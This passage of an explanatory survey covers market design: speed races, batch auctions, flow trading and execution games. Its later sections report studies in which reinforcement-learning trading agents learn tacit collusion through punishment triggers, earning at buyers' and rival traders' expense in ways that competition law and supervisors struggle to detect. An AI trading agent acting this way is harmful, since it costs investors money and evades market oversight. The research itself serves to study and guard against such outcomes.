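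The average race was worth about £2, or slightly more than half a tick. Together, the races cost other traders about 0.53 basis points of the value they traded, or roughly 50p on a £10,000 order. The average effective spread was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that this would save about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, not counting futures, bonds and currencies. A household's share would be too small to worry about when saving for retirement, but a large fund's share would be substantial.

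These estimates depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest gap between messages in a race | Races per day, average FTSE 100 share | Share of volume in races | Implied cut in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Main estimate (varies, about 200 on average) | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

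The main estimate is the most defensible. With a 3-millisecond gap, some of the "losers" may have been reacting to the winner. But every version misses cases in which one firm was so far ahead that the others didn't bother to send a message.

Real races are also messier than those in the model. 22% of them had lost money when measured a second later, so some of the signals that triggered them were unreliable. About 12% seem to have started with an attractive new order in the share's own book rather than with outside news. The 17% saving assumes that market makers would pass everything on to investors and that the tick size wouldn't stop them from narrowing their quotes. One of the three authors had also proposed the remedy, but a sceptic with the same kind of data could repeat the analysis.

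The data are eleven years old and come from one exchange, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight today. It is harder to dismiss the broad finding that races were common, that a few firms won most of them, and that they made up a noticeable part of the cost of trading. The rise in adverse selection after Taiwan gave up batch auctions is consistent with this finding, at least for large companies.

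### What people did in the laboratory

Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, turned the sniping model into a game played for real money. At any moment, each participant could make markets, snipe or stay out. Market makers chose their spread, and both they and the snipers could pay by the second for a faster connection. Software carried out these choices at millisecond speed on exchanges in a remote data centre. A firm might run trading agents in a similar way, with people choosing the strategy and programs sending the orders.

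For this game, the theory predicts that under continuous trading all participants but one will become snipers and everyone will buy speed, while in a batch auction everyone will make markets and nobody will buy speed. People's behavior moved in the predicted directions, though not as far. Aldrich and López Vargas varied how often the value jumped, how often investors arrived and how much speed cost. In every version, the batch auction had less sniping, less spending on speed, lower trading costs and steadier spreads. Temporary shocks also disrupted the continuous market much more.

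This is good evidence that ordinary people can move towards the model's equilibrium, which wasn't obvious in such a fast and noisy game. It is weaker evidence about real exchanges because the experiment uses the model's assumptions, including a value that everybody can see and the ability to close any position at that value immediately. Aldrich and López Vargas acknowledge that their results apply to real markets only to the extent that the model does.

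Older experiments, which had no speed race, were much less favourable to auctions. As Aldrich and López Vargas recount, Vernon Smith and colleagues found in 1982 that continuous trading reached the competitive price faster and more efficiently. In 1993, Friedman found an auction market about as efficient as a continuous one, with narrower spreads. In 2000, Theissen found that auctions gave more accurate opening prices but underreacted to new information. The clearest laboratory advantage for batching therefore appears in markets with a speed race, which batching was meant to solve.

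A later project, based in Cologne and Santa Cruz, aims to compare market designs under stress. Its members include López Vargas and Cramton, one of the original advocates. Marner-Hausen's paper describes the design, participant instructions and first pilots of a laboratory market that can reproduce short crashes. The market draws on the 2010 Flash Crash and on the morning in August 2012 when faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. The project is meant to test whether fast traders keep quoting when prices collapse, and whether a different market design would give them a reason to. The paper provides a better test, but it doesn't yet compare batch and continuous trading.

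### Would traders choose a batch market?

In the laboratory, participants had to use the market they were given. *Strategic Market Choice* (Wah, Hurd and Wellman, 2015) simulated what would happen if traders could choose between a batch market and a continuous one. The simulation's fast and slow traders differed only in how often they returned to the market. A trader who returns rarely leaves old orders standing, and others who have seen newer information can trade against them at a profit.

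Each agent estimated the share's final value, adjusted it for its own private reason to buy or sell, and asked for a random extra profit within a set range. An agent's strategy consisted of that range, a rule for accepting a price already on offer, and a choice of market. Wah and colleagues ran most combinations of strategies 20,000 times, recorded the average profits and searched for Nash equilibria. They also put some traders permanently in each market, because otherwise no agent would want to be the first to enter one.

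Slow traders generally did better in equilibrium in the batch market, and they moved there as long as enough others were trading there. Fast traders followed them into whichever market they chose, a pattern Wah and colleagues compare to predators and prey. This partly answers the worry that auctions would drive fast traders away.

The simulation can't show whether sniping would survive in the last moments before each auction, because the agents couldn't choose when to send their orders. The agents also didn't learn the way a Q-learning agent does, since the researchers selected among seven ready-made strategies for them. The result is best read as showing that a batch market can keep slow traders once it is busy. It doesn't show how the market would become busy.

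### Batch auctions in operation

Europe has the most experience with frequent batch auctions. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) lists eight venues with periodic auctions, including ones run by Nasdaq, UBS, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. In January 2019, such auctions handled only about 1.5% of European trading volume, and Cboe's accounted for roughly 70% of that. Deutsche Börse's Xetra also runs auctions alongside its continuous market, according to Aldridge.

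These auctions are small, but they seem to attract the slower traders they should. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite Ibikunle and Zhang's study of UK-listed shares, which found that auction volume rose when latency arbitrage increased. Ibikunle and Zhang interpret this as slower traders seeking protection, as the prey did in the simulation. But these auctions still depend on the continuous market for their prices.

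The same limit applies to OneChronos, a private US venue for trading shares that opened in 2022. It holds auctions many times a second and lets traders link orders, so that buying one stock can depend on selling another. US rules generally bar it from trading at worse prices than the best quotes displayed on the exchanges, so its auctions take place inside a spread that continuous markets have already set. It does show that a venue can run very frequent auctions with complicated orders, despite a once common objection that this was impractical.

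Designers of blockchain markets are using similar timing, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) models one-second intervals on Ethereum. No large stock exchange has switched its main market from continuous trading to sub-second auctions, partly because exchanges make money by selling speed. The strongest claim for batching is that it would lower costs across a whole market. The evidence for that claim still comes from the London estimates, laboratory experiments and Taiwan's much slower auctions.

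### How long the interval should be

A long interval between auctions nearly removes the advantage of speed but lets prices go stale, while a short one allows some sniping. Aldridge describes the total cost as U-shaped. Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested intervals such as a tenth of a second, which is more than a thousand times the average winning margin in London but too short for a person to notice. Eibelshäuser and Smetak report that Fricke and Gerig's estimate from US data is about half a second. Du and Zhu's figures for heavily traded shares are far shorter. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) reports that Jusselin and colleagues calculated the best length from Euronext data and found that auctions often did better than order books.

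These estimates of the best interval differ, but most are consistent with auctions slow enough to end microsecond races and fast enough to keep prices current.

Some critics expect traders to race to be the last to act before each auction. Exchanges could clear at random times to prevent this, but Wah and colleagues argue that it would make no difference. A fixed time gives a fast trader a reliable advantage during a brief window at the end, while a random time gives the trader a small chance of an advantage throughout the interval, and the expected value is the same. The race is limited by the share of news that falls in the window and by price competition among the traders who catch it.

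### When some traders know more

The most serious theoretical objection concerns private information, which the sniping model leaves out. Eibelshäuser and Smetak included it and found that batch auctions can then cost investors more than continuous trading, even when market makers compete perfectly.

A variation on their example shows why. Cara has two shares to sell in a batch auction. Because some buyers know more than she does, each buy order suggests the shares are worth more. If one order arrives, each share is worth $10.02, and if two arrive, each is worth $10.04. The two cases are equally likely, and Cara can't see which has happened until the auction is over. An obvious competitive quote would be one share at $10.02 and the other at $10.04. She would sell one share at $10.02 if there were one buyer and both at $10.04 if there were two, breaking even either way.

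But Cara can do better by asking $10.03 for the first share. With one buyer, she now makes a cent. With two, the price is still $10.04 and she still breaks even.

Normally a rival would undercut her. Suppose Dan offers a single share at $10.02. If one buyer comes, he sells at $10.02 and makes nothing. If two come, they buy the two cheapest shares, his and Cara's first one, and both shares trade at $10.03 although they are worth $10.04. Dan loses a cent, so he stays out and Cara keeps her markup. A continuous market doesn't have this problem, because the seller sees the first order and can raise the price before the second one arrives.

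Continuous trading is cheaper than batching when trading is heavy and private information is common compared with public news, while batching is cheaper when public news is the main danger. The batch interval also matters, because the markup comes from uncertainty about how many orders are in the batch, and a very short batch will rarely contain more than one. Relatedly, Haas and colleagues conclude that longer intervals reduce sniping but make it more likely that several informed traders will be in the same auction.

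Eibelshäuser and Smetak also propose letting traders make their quotes depend on the surplus of buyers or sellers in the auction. Cara's rivals could then offer one price for a batch with one buyer and another for a batch with two, which brings the markup back to zero in the model. This would also make bidding more complicated, though that is less of a burden for software than for people.

The markup in the unmodified auction is part of the Nash equilibrium, so it can arise without collusion. A supervisor who sees learning agents profit as market makers in a batch auction therefore can't conclude from the profit alone that they have learned to collude.

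## The case for building gradual trading into the rules

In both batch auctions and continuous order books, an ordinary order offers its whole quantity at once, but large investors rarely want to trade that way. Kyle and Lee (2017), in *Toward a Fully Continuous Exchange*, describe a fund that wants to buy 10,000 shares of a $40 stock that trades about a million shares a day. They estimate that this order, only 1% of the day's trading, will push the price up by about 8 cents however carefully the fund trades, and by more if it trades badly.

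The fund splits its order for two reasons. A limited number of shares are on offer near the current price at any moment, so buying gradually gives new sellers time to arrive. Smaller orders also reveal less of what the fund knows, as in the Kyle market, and hide how much it still plans to buy. Large investors now trade this way, as the economist Fischer Black predicted in 1971 that they would once computers ran the exchanges.

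Splitting the order takes a lot of work, though. If the fund sends 100 orders for 100 shares each and keeps them close to the market price, it has to revise them whenever the price moves, which for this stock is every three or four seconds. Kyle and Lee estimate the purchase could take tens of thousands of messages. Advocates of gradual trading want the exchange to do this work for everyone.

### How fast to sell

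In 2000, Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published what became the standard model for deciding how fast to trade. A seller has a fixed number of shares and a deadline. Each sale has a temporary impact, which lowers the price of that sale alone, and a permanent impact, which lowers the price of every later sale. The price also moves at random. The seller picks the schedule that minimises

expected cost + risk aversion × variance of cost

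The cost of selling is the value of the shares at the starting price minus the cash the seller receives. Selling gradually reduces the part of this cost that comes from temporary impact. Doubling the size of a sale doubles both the discount per share and the number of shares sold at that discount, so splitting one sale into two equal parts halves the temporary impact cost. Random price moves are a reason to sell sooner, because unsold shares may lose value while the seller waits. A seller who doesn't mind risk sells the same amount in every period, while a risk-averse seller sells more at the start.

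When a fund splits one purchase into hundreds of orders, buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and this pattern can last for thousands of trades. Traders who copied each other would produce similar runs. In 2015, Bence Tóth, Imon Palit, Fabrizio Lillo and Doyne Farmer distinguished between these explanations using London Stock Exchange data that identified the broker behind each order. Over periods of up to a few hours, the runs came overwhelmingly from the same brokers continuing in the same direction, which points to splitting. This isn't conclusive, because a broker can have many clients, but Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with more detailed data from Tokyo.

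Anyone who spots such a run can guess that more orders are coming and trade ahead of them. An investor who splits an order therefore has to think about what others will do.

### When two sellers split at once

Suppose two sellers each have one unit to sell over two periods. Selling a unit lowers the seller's own price by $2 for that sale only, and lowers everyone's price in the second period by $1. If one seller sells *v* in the first period while the rival sells *w*, the first seller's cost is

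2*v*² + (*v* + *w*)(1 − *v*) + 2(1 − *v*)²

The first and last terms are temporary impact in the two periods. The middle term is the permanent impact of both sellers' early sales on what the first seller has left.

| | First seller sells early | Rival sells early | First seller's cost | Rival's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.500 | $1.500 |
| First seller speeds up | 0.583 | 0.5 | $1.479 | $1.542 |
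| Nash equilibrium | 0.6 | 0.6 | $1.520 | $1.520 |

A lone seller would do best to sell half early and half late. With a rival present, each seller wants to sell before the other pushes the price down. If both start with equal halves, one seller can save about two cents by selling 0.583 early instead, which costs the rival four cents. The rival then sells more early too, and they end up at the equilibrium of 0.6, where both pay more than if they had kept to equal halves.

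The equilibrium cost of $1.52 is the competitive benchmark here, so two sellers who each pay less have reached a supra-competitive outcome. Selling in equal halves would give them the lowest combined cost.

### What learning agents do in this game

Real investors face the same problem. Lillo and Macrì (2024), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, cite an analysis of many real executions in which an investor's costs depended strongly on whether others were trading the same asset. They gave a longer version of the game to two deep reinforcement learning agents. Each agent had to sell 100 shares over ten periods, with the price starting at $10. It could see the time, its remaining shares and the latest price, but nothing about the other agent.

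After 5,000 practice rounds, the agents' average schedule was close to equal slices, much slower than the equilibrium schedule. When little besides the agents' own sales moved prices, both sellers' trading costs were usually below the benchmark. With moderate random price movement, this happened in about half the runs. In the others, one agent sold faster and gained at the slower one's expense.

Lillo and Macrì also made one agent follow the equilibrium schedule while the other learned, and the learner came to match that schedule. So the learning method can reach the competitive outcome, and the agents depart from it when both are learning. Lillo and Macrì don't call this departure collusion, because they didn't test whether an agent would punish a rival for breaking away.

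Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, suspected that parts of this set-up had favoured the result. The agents' random experiments had centred on equal slices, although Lillo and Macrì got similar results when they centred them on the equilibrium. The agents had also moved one after the other, which could have leaked information within a period. In the new version, both agents moved at once and explored all possible sales evenly, and temporary impact depended on their combined sales. The table shows the results as the agents received more information.

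| What the agents could use | Cost compared with the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nothing during the sale (schedule fixed in advance) | Matched it |
| Time, shares left and current price | Stayed close to it |
| The same, in a network built to give price more weight | Mostly close, sometimes higher |
| The same, plus earlier prices and their own earlier sales | Lower for both sellers in many runs |

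Only the agents with memory beat the benchmark reliably. They began at roughly the equilibrium pace, slowed towards equal slices in the middle of the sale, and sold the remainder as the deadline approached. Even after 60,000 rounds of training, they didn't fully reach equal slices.

As a pair, the memory agents saved less than 5% of their trading costs compared with the equilibrium. With the study's numbers, each seller's cost on $1,000 of shares is about $13.66 at the equilibrium and $13.00 with equal slices, and the memory agents' costs fell between the two.

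Memory probably helps because it lets an agent work out what its rival has done. An agent that knows how far the price fell, and how much of the fall its own sales caused, can attribute the rest to the other seller. This was unusually easy in Koulouris and Campajola's simulation, where almost nothing else moved the price. It would be harder on a real exchange, where thousands of other traders also move the price.

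The choice of benchmark also matters. Koulouris and Campajola repeated the fixed-schedule test with temporary impact that depended only on an agent's own sales, as in the earlier study. These agents couldn't respond to each other, yet their costs were about 2% below the equilibrium cost for that market. They had settled on the equilibrium schedule for the other kind of impact. A supervisor who looked only at their costs could have mistaken this for cooperation.

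The training reward, as the paper describes it, penalises large trades, which pushes agents towards trades of equal size whatever their rival does. The agents without memory stayed close to the benchmark despite this penalty, so the evidence that memory has an effect is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the saving.

When both sellers save, their savings come from buyers, who pay slightly more for the shares. Lillo and Macrì argue that other traders lose too, because slower selling makes prices take longer to reflect the sellers' information. That concern is reasonable if the sellers know something about the share's value, but weaker if they only need cash. Neither study simulated the other traders who would bear the loss.

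### An order that trades at a chosen rate

Kyle and Lee propose a new kind of order, which they call a continuous scaled limit order. Besides a total quantity, it gives a maximum speed and two prices. Gita might ask to buy up to 10,000 shares at no more than one share per second, at full speed if the price is $40.00 or lower and not at all if it is $40.01 or higher. Between those prices, her speed falls in a straight line:

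speed = maximum speed × (upper price − market price) / (upper price − lower price)

The exchange adds up all the buying speeds and all the selling speeds at each price, and sets the price at which the two totals are equal. If Hugo wants to sell on matching terms and nobody else is present, the price is $40.005 and they trade half a share per second. The exchange keeps track of the fractions and settles any leftover part of a share in cash at the end of the day.

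Now suppose a fast trader joins and offers to buy up to two shares per second over the same price range. The price rises to $40.0075. Hugo sells 0.75 shares per second, of which Gita gets 0.25 and the fast trader 0.5. On an ordinary exchange with a one-cent tick, the fast trader could buy from Hugo at $40.00 and sell to Gita at $40.01, earning a cent per share. Under gradual trading, all three trade at the same price and there is no queue to be first in, so the fast trader profits only by predicting where the price will go next.

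Gradual orders also limit sniping. Suppose Gita leaves an ordinary order to buy all 10,000 shares at $40.00, and news cuts the value of the stock to $39.80. A sniper who reacts before she does can sell her all 10,000 shares, and she loses $2,000. If she were instead buying one share per second and cancelled within a second, she would lose less than 20 cents. Few professional investors would leave the whole order exposed, though, and one who split it into pieces of 100 shares would lose $20 on the piece that was waiting. Gradual orders would most help traders who can't split their orders so finely, including slow AI agents, which would have only a share or so at risk while they read the news.

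Kyle and Lee argue that batch auctions don't solve this problem by themselves. If an exchange holds auctions every two seconds instead of every second, the share of auctions in which snipers catch a stale order halves. But a trader splitting an order will put twice as much into each auction, so the expected loss stays the same. They point to Taiwan in the late 1990s, where institutions spread their trades over many auctions while individuals sent fewer orders, which they attribute to the cost of sending messages. The argument is weaker when snipers have to outbid each other, as they often would have in the London data.

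### Flow trading

Budish and Cramton, who had proposed frequent batch auctions, later worked with Kyle, Lee and David Malec on *Flow Trading* (2023), which keeps the gradual orders but clears them in batches, perhaps once a second. The design also lets traders buy and sell whole portfolios. This requires batches because an exchange can only price several assets together if it handles their orders at the same moment.

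A flow order has five parts:

- the portfolio, given as a weight for each asset, with negative weights for assets to sell
- a price at or below which the trader buys at full speed
- a higher price at which the trader stops buying
- the most to buy in each auction
- the total to buy before the order ends

A trader who wants to spread a purchase evenly over the day sets the prices high enough that the order always trades at its maximum rate. A trader who thinks the prices of two similar stocks have drifted apart can buy one and sell the other in a single order.

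The exchange sets one price per asset, so the buyer of a portfolio doesn't have to find someone selling the same portfolio. Suppose a fund wants to buy pairs of shares A and B, ten pairs per auction if a pair costs $50 and none if it costs $51. One trader offers no shares of A at $20 and ten at $21. Another offers no shares of B at $30 and ten at $31. Between these prices, each quantity changes in a straight line. At $20.33 for A and $30.33 for B, a pair costs about $50.67, so the fund wants 3.33 pairs and each seller offers 3.33 shares.

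With thousands of portfolios, the exchange has to find prices at which purchases and sales balance for every asset at once. In many markets, such prices may not exist or may take too long to compute. Budish and colleagues prove that they always exist here, because every trader buys less of a portfolio as its price rises. The exchange itself trades tiny amounts of each asset so that only one set of prices balances purchases and sales. On an ordinary workstation, their program cleared 500 assets and 100,000 orders in about 0.15 seconds, and 2,000 assets with the same number of orders in 1.1 seconds. The US stock market has about 7,000 assets, so the need for better hardware or software to clear all of them in a one-second auction is a minor obstacle.

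Flow trading would save investors much of the cost of splitting their orders. Institutions paid about $9 billion in commissions on US share trades in 2021, partly for the complex systems that manage their orders, although nobody has estimated how much of that sum flow trading would save. It would also allow prices in tiny fractions of a cent without a large increase in messages. Small investors would pay almost no spread, and anyone could check a trade against the published prices.

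Fast traders would gain less from their speed. Many firms could offer to buy an index future and sell the matching fund, or the reverse, in the same auction. They would compete on price to close any gap between the future and the fund, and investors would keep most of the money that now goes to the fastest firm.

### What gradual orders leave unsolved

Large orders would still move prices under flow trading. Budish and colleagues say that it doesn't fix problems caused by market power or private information, and that traders would still have to think strategically about their impact. Flow trading makes it cheaper to split an order but doesn't change a trader's best response to a rival. The two sellers in the earlier example could each submit an order that sells equal amounts in both periods, but either would still save money by choosing a faster one.

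A flow market might also make quiet cooperation between learning agents easier. After each auction, the exchange would publish prices and the total demand for each asset, though not individual orders. In Koulouris and Campajola's simulation, the agents that beat the equilibrium were the ones that remembered such information. But a flow market would also mix two cooperating agents' orders with everyone else's, which could make cooperation harder. Neither of the execution studies used flow orders, so the size of this risk is unknown.

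Some traders, such as a bank hedging an option, need to trade quickly. Kyle and Lee reply that such a trader can choose a very high speed and pay for the extra price impact. They doubt that many would, because traders in models who account for their own impact prefer to trade slowly. But they would also limit the fastest orders. In their example, an order fast enough to trade a whole day's volume within five minutes would have to take at least five seconds, so that two parties couldn't complete a huge private deal before others could join. A bank with an urgent hedge might reasonably prefer today's order book.

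Gradual trading alone doesn't prevent crashes. The Flash Crash of 2010 followed a sale of about $4 billion in stock index futures by a program that was already splitting its order. The program aimed for about 9% of trading volume, regardless of price or time. As volume rose, partly because of its own sales, it sold faster, and it finished in about 20 minutes instead of several hours. An order with a fixed maximum number of shares per second can't speed up like this. A careless trader could still set the maximum too high, so Kyle and Lee add a limit on how fast the price may move, for example five cents immediately and then one cent per second.

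A flow order also can't express some conditions, such as buying at least 100 shares or none, or buying one stock only if another is expensive enough. Budish and colleagues accept these limits because they keep prices computable, and suggest that traders can approximate such conditions by watching prices and revising their orders. Programs can do this more easily than people, but the revisions bring back some of the messages the design was meant to eliminate.

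Kyle and Lee expect traders to move voluntarily to an exchange with gradual orders, because snipers could easily exploit ordinary orders left on a rival exchange. No major stock exchange has adopted either design, so this prediction is untested.

The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment. Friedman, Li and López Vargas (2026), in *A Laboratory Test of Flow Trading*, compared a flow market, where orders are filled gradually, with an ordinary continuous market. The traders were people, according to LEEPS Lab's *Flow Markets*. They sent fewer and larger orders in the flow market, which suggests that they let the exchange split their orders. Prices were steadier, and it was easier to trade without moving them. But the volume of trade was about the same, the asset was no more likely to reach the people who valued it most, and prices were no more accurate. The experiment had only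 one asset, so it couldn't test whether trading in portfolios would add anything.

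## The case that tacit collusion is the main danger

Batch auctions and flow trading both depend on traders competing. Ben is safe from snipers in a batch auction because two snipers who want the same outdated offer bid it up to its fair value. If the two learned to keep their bids low and share the profit, Ben would lose money again. Those who regard tacit collusion as the main danger think learning agents could discover this restraint under almost any matching rule. Competition law would offer little protection, because it requires evidence of communication or shared intent, and these agents could collude without either.

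### Why a rival might not undercut

Han (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, gives an example in which two market makers compete for one order per round, each charging a half-spread of either 80 cents or 41 cents. The market maker who charges less wins the order, and if both charge the same, they split it. The table shows what a market maker earns, in cents.

| | Rival charges 80 | Rival charges 41 |
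|---|---|---|
| Charge 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Charge 41 | 41 | 20.5 |

In a single round, charging 41 cents is better whatever the rival does. So at the Nash equilibrium both charge 41 cents and each earns 20.5 cents, about half of what it could have earned.

Repetition changes this. Suppose each charges 80 until somebody undercuts, and 41 forever afterwards. Let *C* be the profit from cooperating, *D* the profit from undercutting and *N* the profit at the Nash equilibrium. As in Q-learning, δ is the weight on next round's profit. Cooperating forever is worth *C*/(1 − δ), and undercutting now is worth *D* plus the value of the Nash profit from the next round on. The high charge survives if

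*C*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*)

In the example, the right side is 1/20.5, or about 5%. Undercutting earns one extra cent today and costs 19.5 cents in every later round, so even a very impatient market maker would keep the high charge. The threshold is this low because the only way to undercut is to halve the charge. If 79 cents were also allowed, undercutting would earn 79 cents at once, and the threshold would rise to 67%.

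For this to work, each market maker must be able to detect undercutting and must expect a response. A short price war is enough punishment if it costs the undercutter more than the undercutting gained.

### The pricing experiment that started the debate

Researchers already knew that learning programs sometimes settle on high prices, but the programs might simply have learned badly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) examined the strategies that produced those prices.

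Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers tended to buy the cheaper one. The Nash price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price a little over 1.9. Each firm's Q-learning agent chose among 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. Its memory held both firms' prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. A run ended once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and each setting had 1,000 runs.

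Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The average index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation rate.

To test whether the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of trained agents and forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its own price in the next round, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable for the agent that made it in more than 95% of cases, and it reduced that agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average. After a small forced cut, both agents then cut their prices by more than the original cut, which would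 be unlikely if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point.

The agents weren't making large mistakes either. In about half the runs at the settings studied most closely, neither agent could have done better against the other's strategy, and the average shortfall was 0.2%. The table shows how the index changed with the market.

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
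| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, with random changes in demand | 70–80% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Two firms that put a weight of 0.35 on the next round | 16% |

The last row agrees with the inequality, which gives a threshold of about 40% in this market. The price grid alone could account for up to 12 points of the remaining 16. Agents without memory, which can't punish anyone, also priced close to the competitive level.

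This is strong evidence that simple programs can learn tacit collusion by trial and error. But with typical settings, the agents needed about 850,000 rounds to learn it, which would take years for a shop that changes its prices every few minutes. Their strategies were also specific to the partners they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new rivals, the index fell from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

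Financial markets are fast enough to remove the first obstacle, since millions of rounds could take place within days or hours. But a trader on an anonymous exchange usually can't see who sent which order, whereas a shop can look up its rival's price.

### The same temptation in the Kyle market

Informed traders collude by trading less, like the pair in the earlier example who each bought 500 shares instead of 667. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives general benchmarks for such a pair. If the typical surprise in value and the typical noise order both equal 1, and value and price are measured from the starting price, then the price is λ(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *u*).

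The first trader expects to earn *x*₁(*v* − λ*x*₁ − λ*x*₂), which is greatest at *x*₁ = (*v* − λ*x*₂)/2λ. The second trader faces the same problem, so at the Nash equilibrium each orders *v*/3λ. A trader's intensity, β, is the order per unit of value, so β = 1/3λ. The market maker's best estimate of value from the total order requires λ = 2β/(4β² + 1). Solving the two equations gives λ = √2/3, or about 0.47, and β ≈ 0.71.

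A cartel would instead place a total order of *v*/2λ, which maximizes the pair's combined profit, and split the order equally. If λ stays at 0.47, each trader's intensity is 0.53.

| | Intensity | Part of the surprise that reaches the price | Trader's profit (Nash = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.71 each | 2/3 | 1 |
| Cartel | 0.53 each | 1/2 | 9/8, or 1.125 |
| One trader leaves the cartel | 0.80 against 0.53 | 5/8 | 1.27 for the one who leaves |

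A trader's profit is the intensity times the fraction of the surprise that the price does not yet reflect. That is 0.71 × 1/3 = 0.236 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.265 in the cartel, so a trader earns 9/8 as much in the cartel. Putting the last column into the inequality gives a threshold of about 53%. Agents that trade many times a day should put far more weight than that on the next round.

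These figures assume that the market maker doesn't react. A market maker who noticed the smaller orders would realise that a given total order flow now signals a bigger surprise, and would raise λ. Re-solving the model with a cartel in place gives λ = 0.5, and the cartel's advantage over competition falls from 12.5% to about 6%.

Cheating is harder to detect here than in the pricing game, because each trader sees only the price, which mixes the rival's order with noise. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how a cartel can last under these conditions. Its members hold back as long as the price stays within a normal range, and compete hard for a while whenever it moves outside that range. Noise will sometimes trigger this competition when nobody has cheated. The cartel has to accept these false alarms, because a trigger that noise could never set off would also miss most cheating.

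### Learning to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning agents would find such a strategy. Their market resembles Kyle's, but it has two or more informed agents and runs for many rounds. Each round has a new asset that expires at its end, like an option on its last day. The agents know the asset's value *v* and choose how much to trade.

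The market also has investors who ignore news about the asset. They might be pension funds buying a hedge, or individuals betting that unusual prices will reverse. They buy when the price *p* is below the asset's average value *v̄* and sell when it is above:

amount bought = ξ(*v̄* − *p*)

The market maker tries to avoid both holding a large position and mispricing the asset. When ξ is large, avoiding a large position matters more, so the market maker sets the price at which these investors will absorb the other traders' orders, which is roughly *v̄* plus the total order divided by ξ. When ξ is small, accurate pricing matters more and the market works much like Kyle's.

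Each agent's table had a row for every combination of last round's price, last round's value and the current value, and a column for each of 15 order sizes, giving 46,500 cells. The market maker also learned, estimating its pricing rule from the latest 10,000 rounds. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. Each run continued until no agent had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

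Two agents earned more than the Nash profit at every level of noise. Their advantage was greatest when noise was very low or very high, and it had a different cause in each case.

#### Price triggers

With little noise and a large ξ, the profit index was about 0.75, and the agents earned about 10% more than at the Nash equilibrium. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because a large ξ keeps price impact nearly constant and a perfect cartel would then earn 12.5% more.

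Dou and colleagues shocked the price with an unexpected noise order to see how the trained agents responded. A shock equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on average. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the agents trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts, with a weaker response in the round after that. This is how a trigger works, with no response below a certain threshold and much the same response to any shock above it.

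Forcing one agent to trade more for a single round had a similar effect. That agent gained at the other's expense, then both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When Dou and colleagues removed the last round's price from the agents' tables, the extra profit disappeared. This is the most convincing of the tests, because an agent that can't see the last price can't tell whether another agent has deviated.

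The agents reached this strategy without reasoning about each other. Large orders did well while the agents were all experimenting, so they all adopted them. Once they were all trading heavily, large orders earned less and their estimated value fell. Occasional experiments then showed that small orders earned more after rounds in which the price had moved only moderately. Small orders kept the next price move moderate too, which reinforced their use. After a large price move, large orders still had the higher estimated value, so the agents returned to them, and this served as the punishment.

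#### Over-pruning

With a lot of noise, the agents also held back their trading, but none punished a deviation. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more, it earned a higher profit, its rival lost money, and the rival kept trading as before. Changing the weight the agents put on future profit made almost no difference, although a threat of punishment should work better when that weight is higher.

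The cause was a bias in how the agents learned. Suppose an agent's estimate of the average profit is $30 for a large order, which is correct, and $25 for a small one. If the learning rate is 0.1 and we ignore later rounds, a single $100 loss caused by noise lowers the estimate for the large order to 0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $100 = $17. The small order now looks better, so the agent switches to it and rarely tries the large order again, which leaves the $17 estimate uncorrected.

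If luck had instead produced a $160 profit, the estimate would have risen to $43. The agent would have kept sending large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back towards $30. Only bad luck therefore does lasting damage. Noise affects large orders the most, so the agent wrongly drops those. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. When both agents over-prune, they each earn more than they would by competing.

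#### When each appears

| Investors who ignore news | Noise | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Many (large ξ) | Low | Price triggers |
| Many (large ξ) | High | Over-pruning |
| Few (small ξ) | Any level | Over-pruning |

In a market like Kyle's, lower noise does not make cheating easier to spot, which explains the last row. When the noise halves, the market maker doubles the price impact and informed traders respond by halving their orders, so the price ends up as noisy as before.

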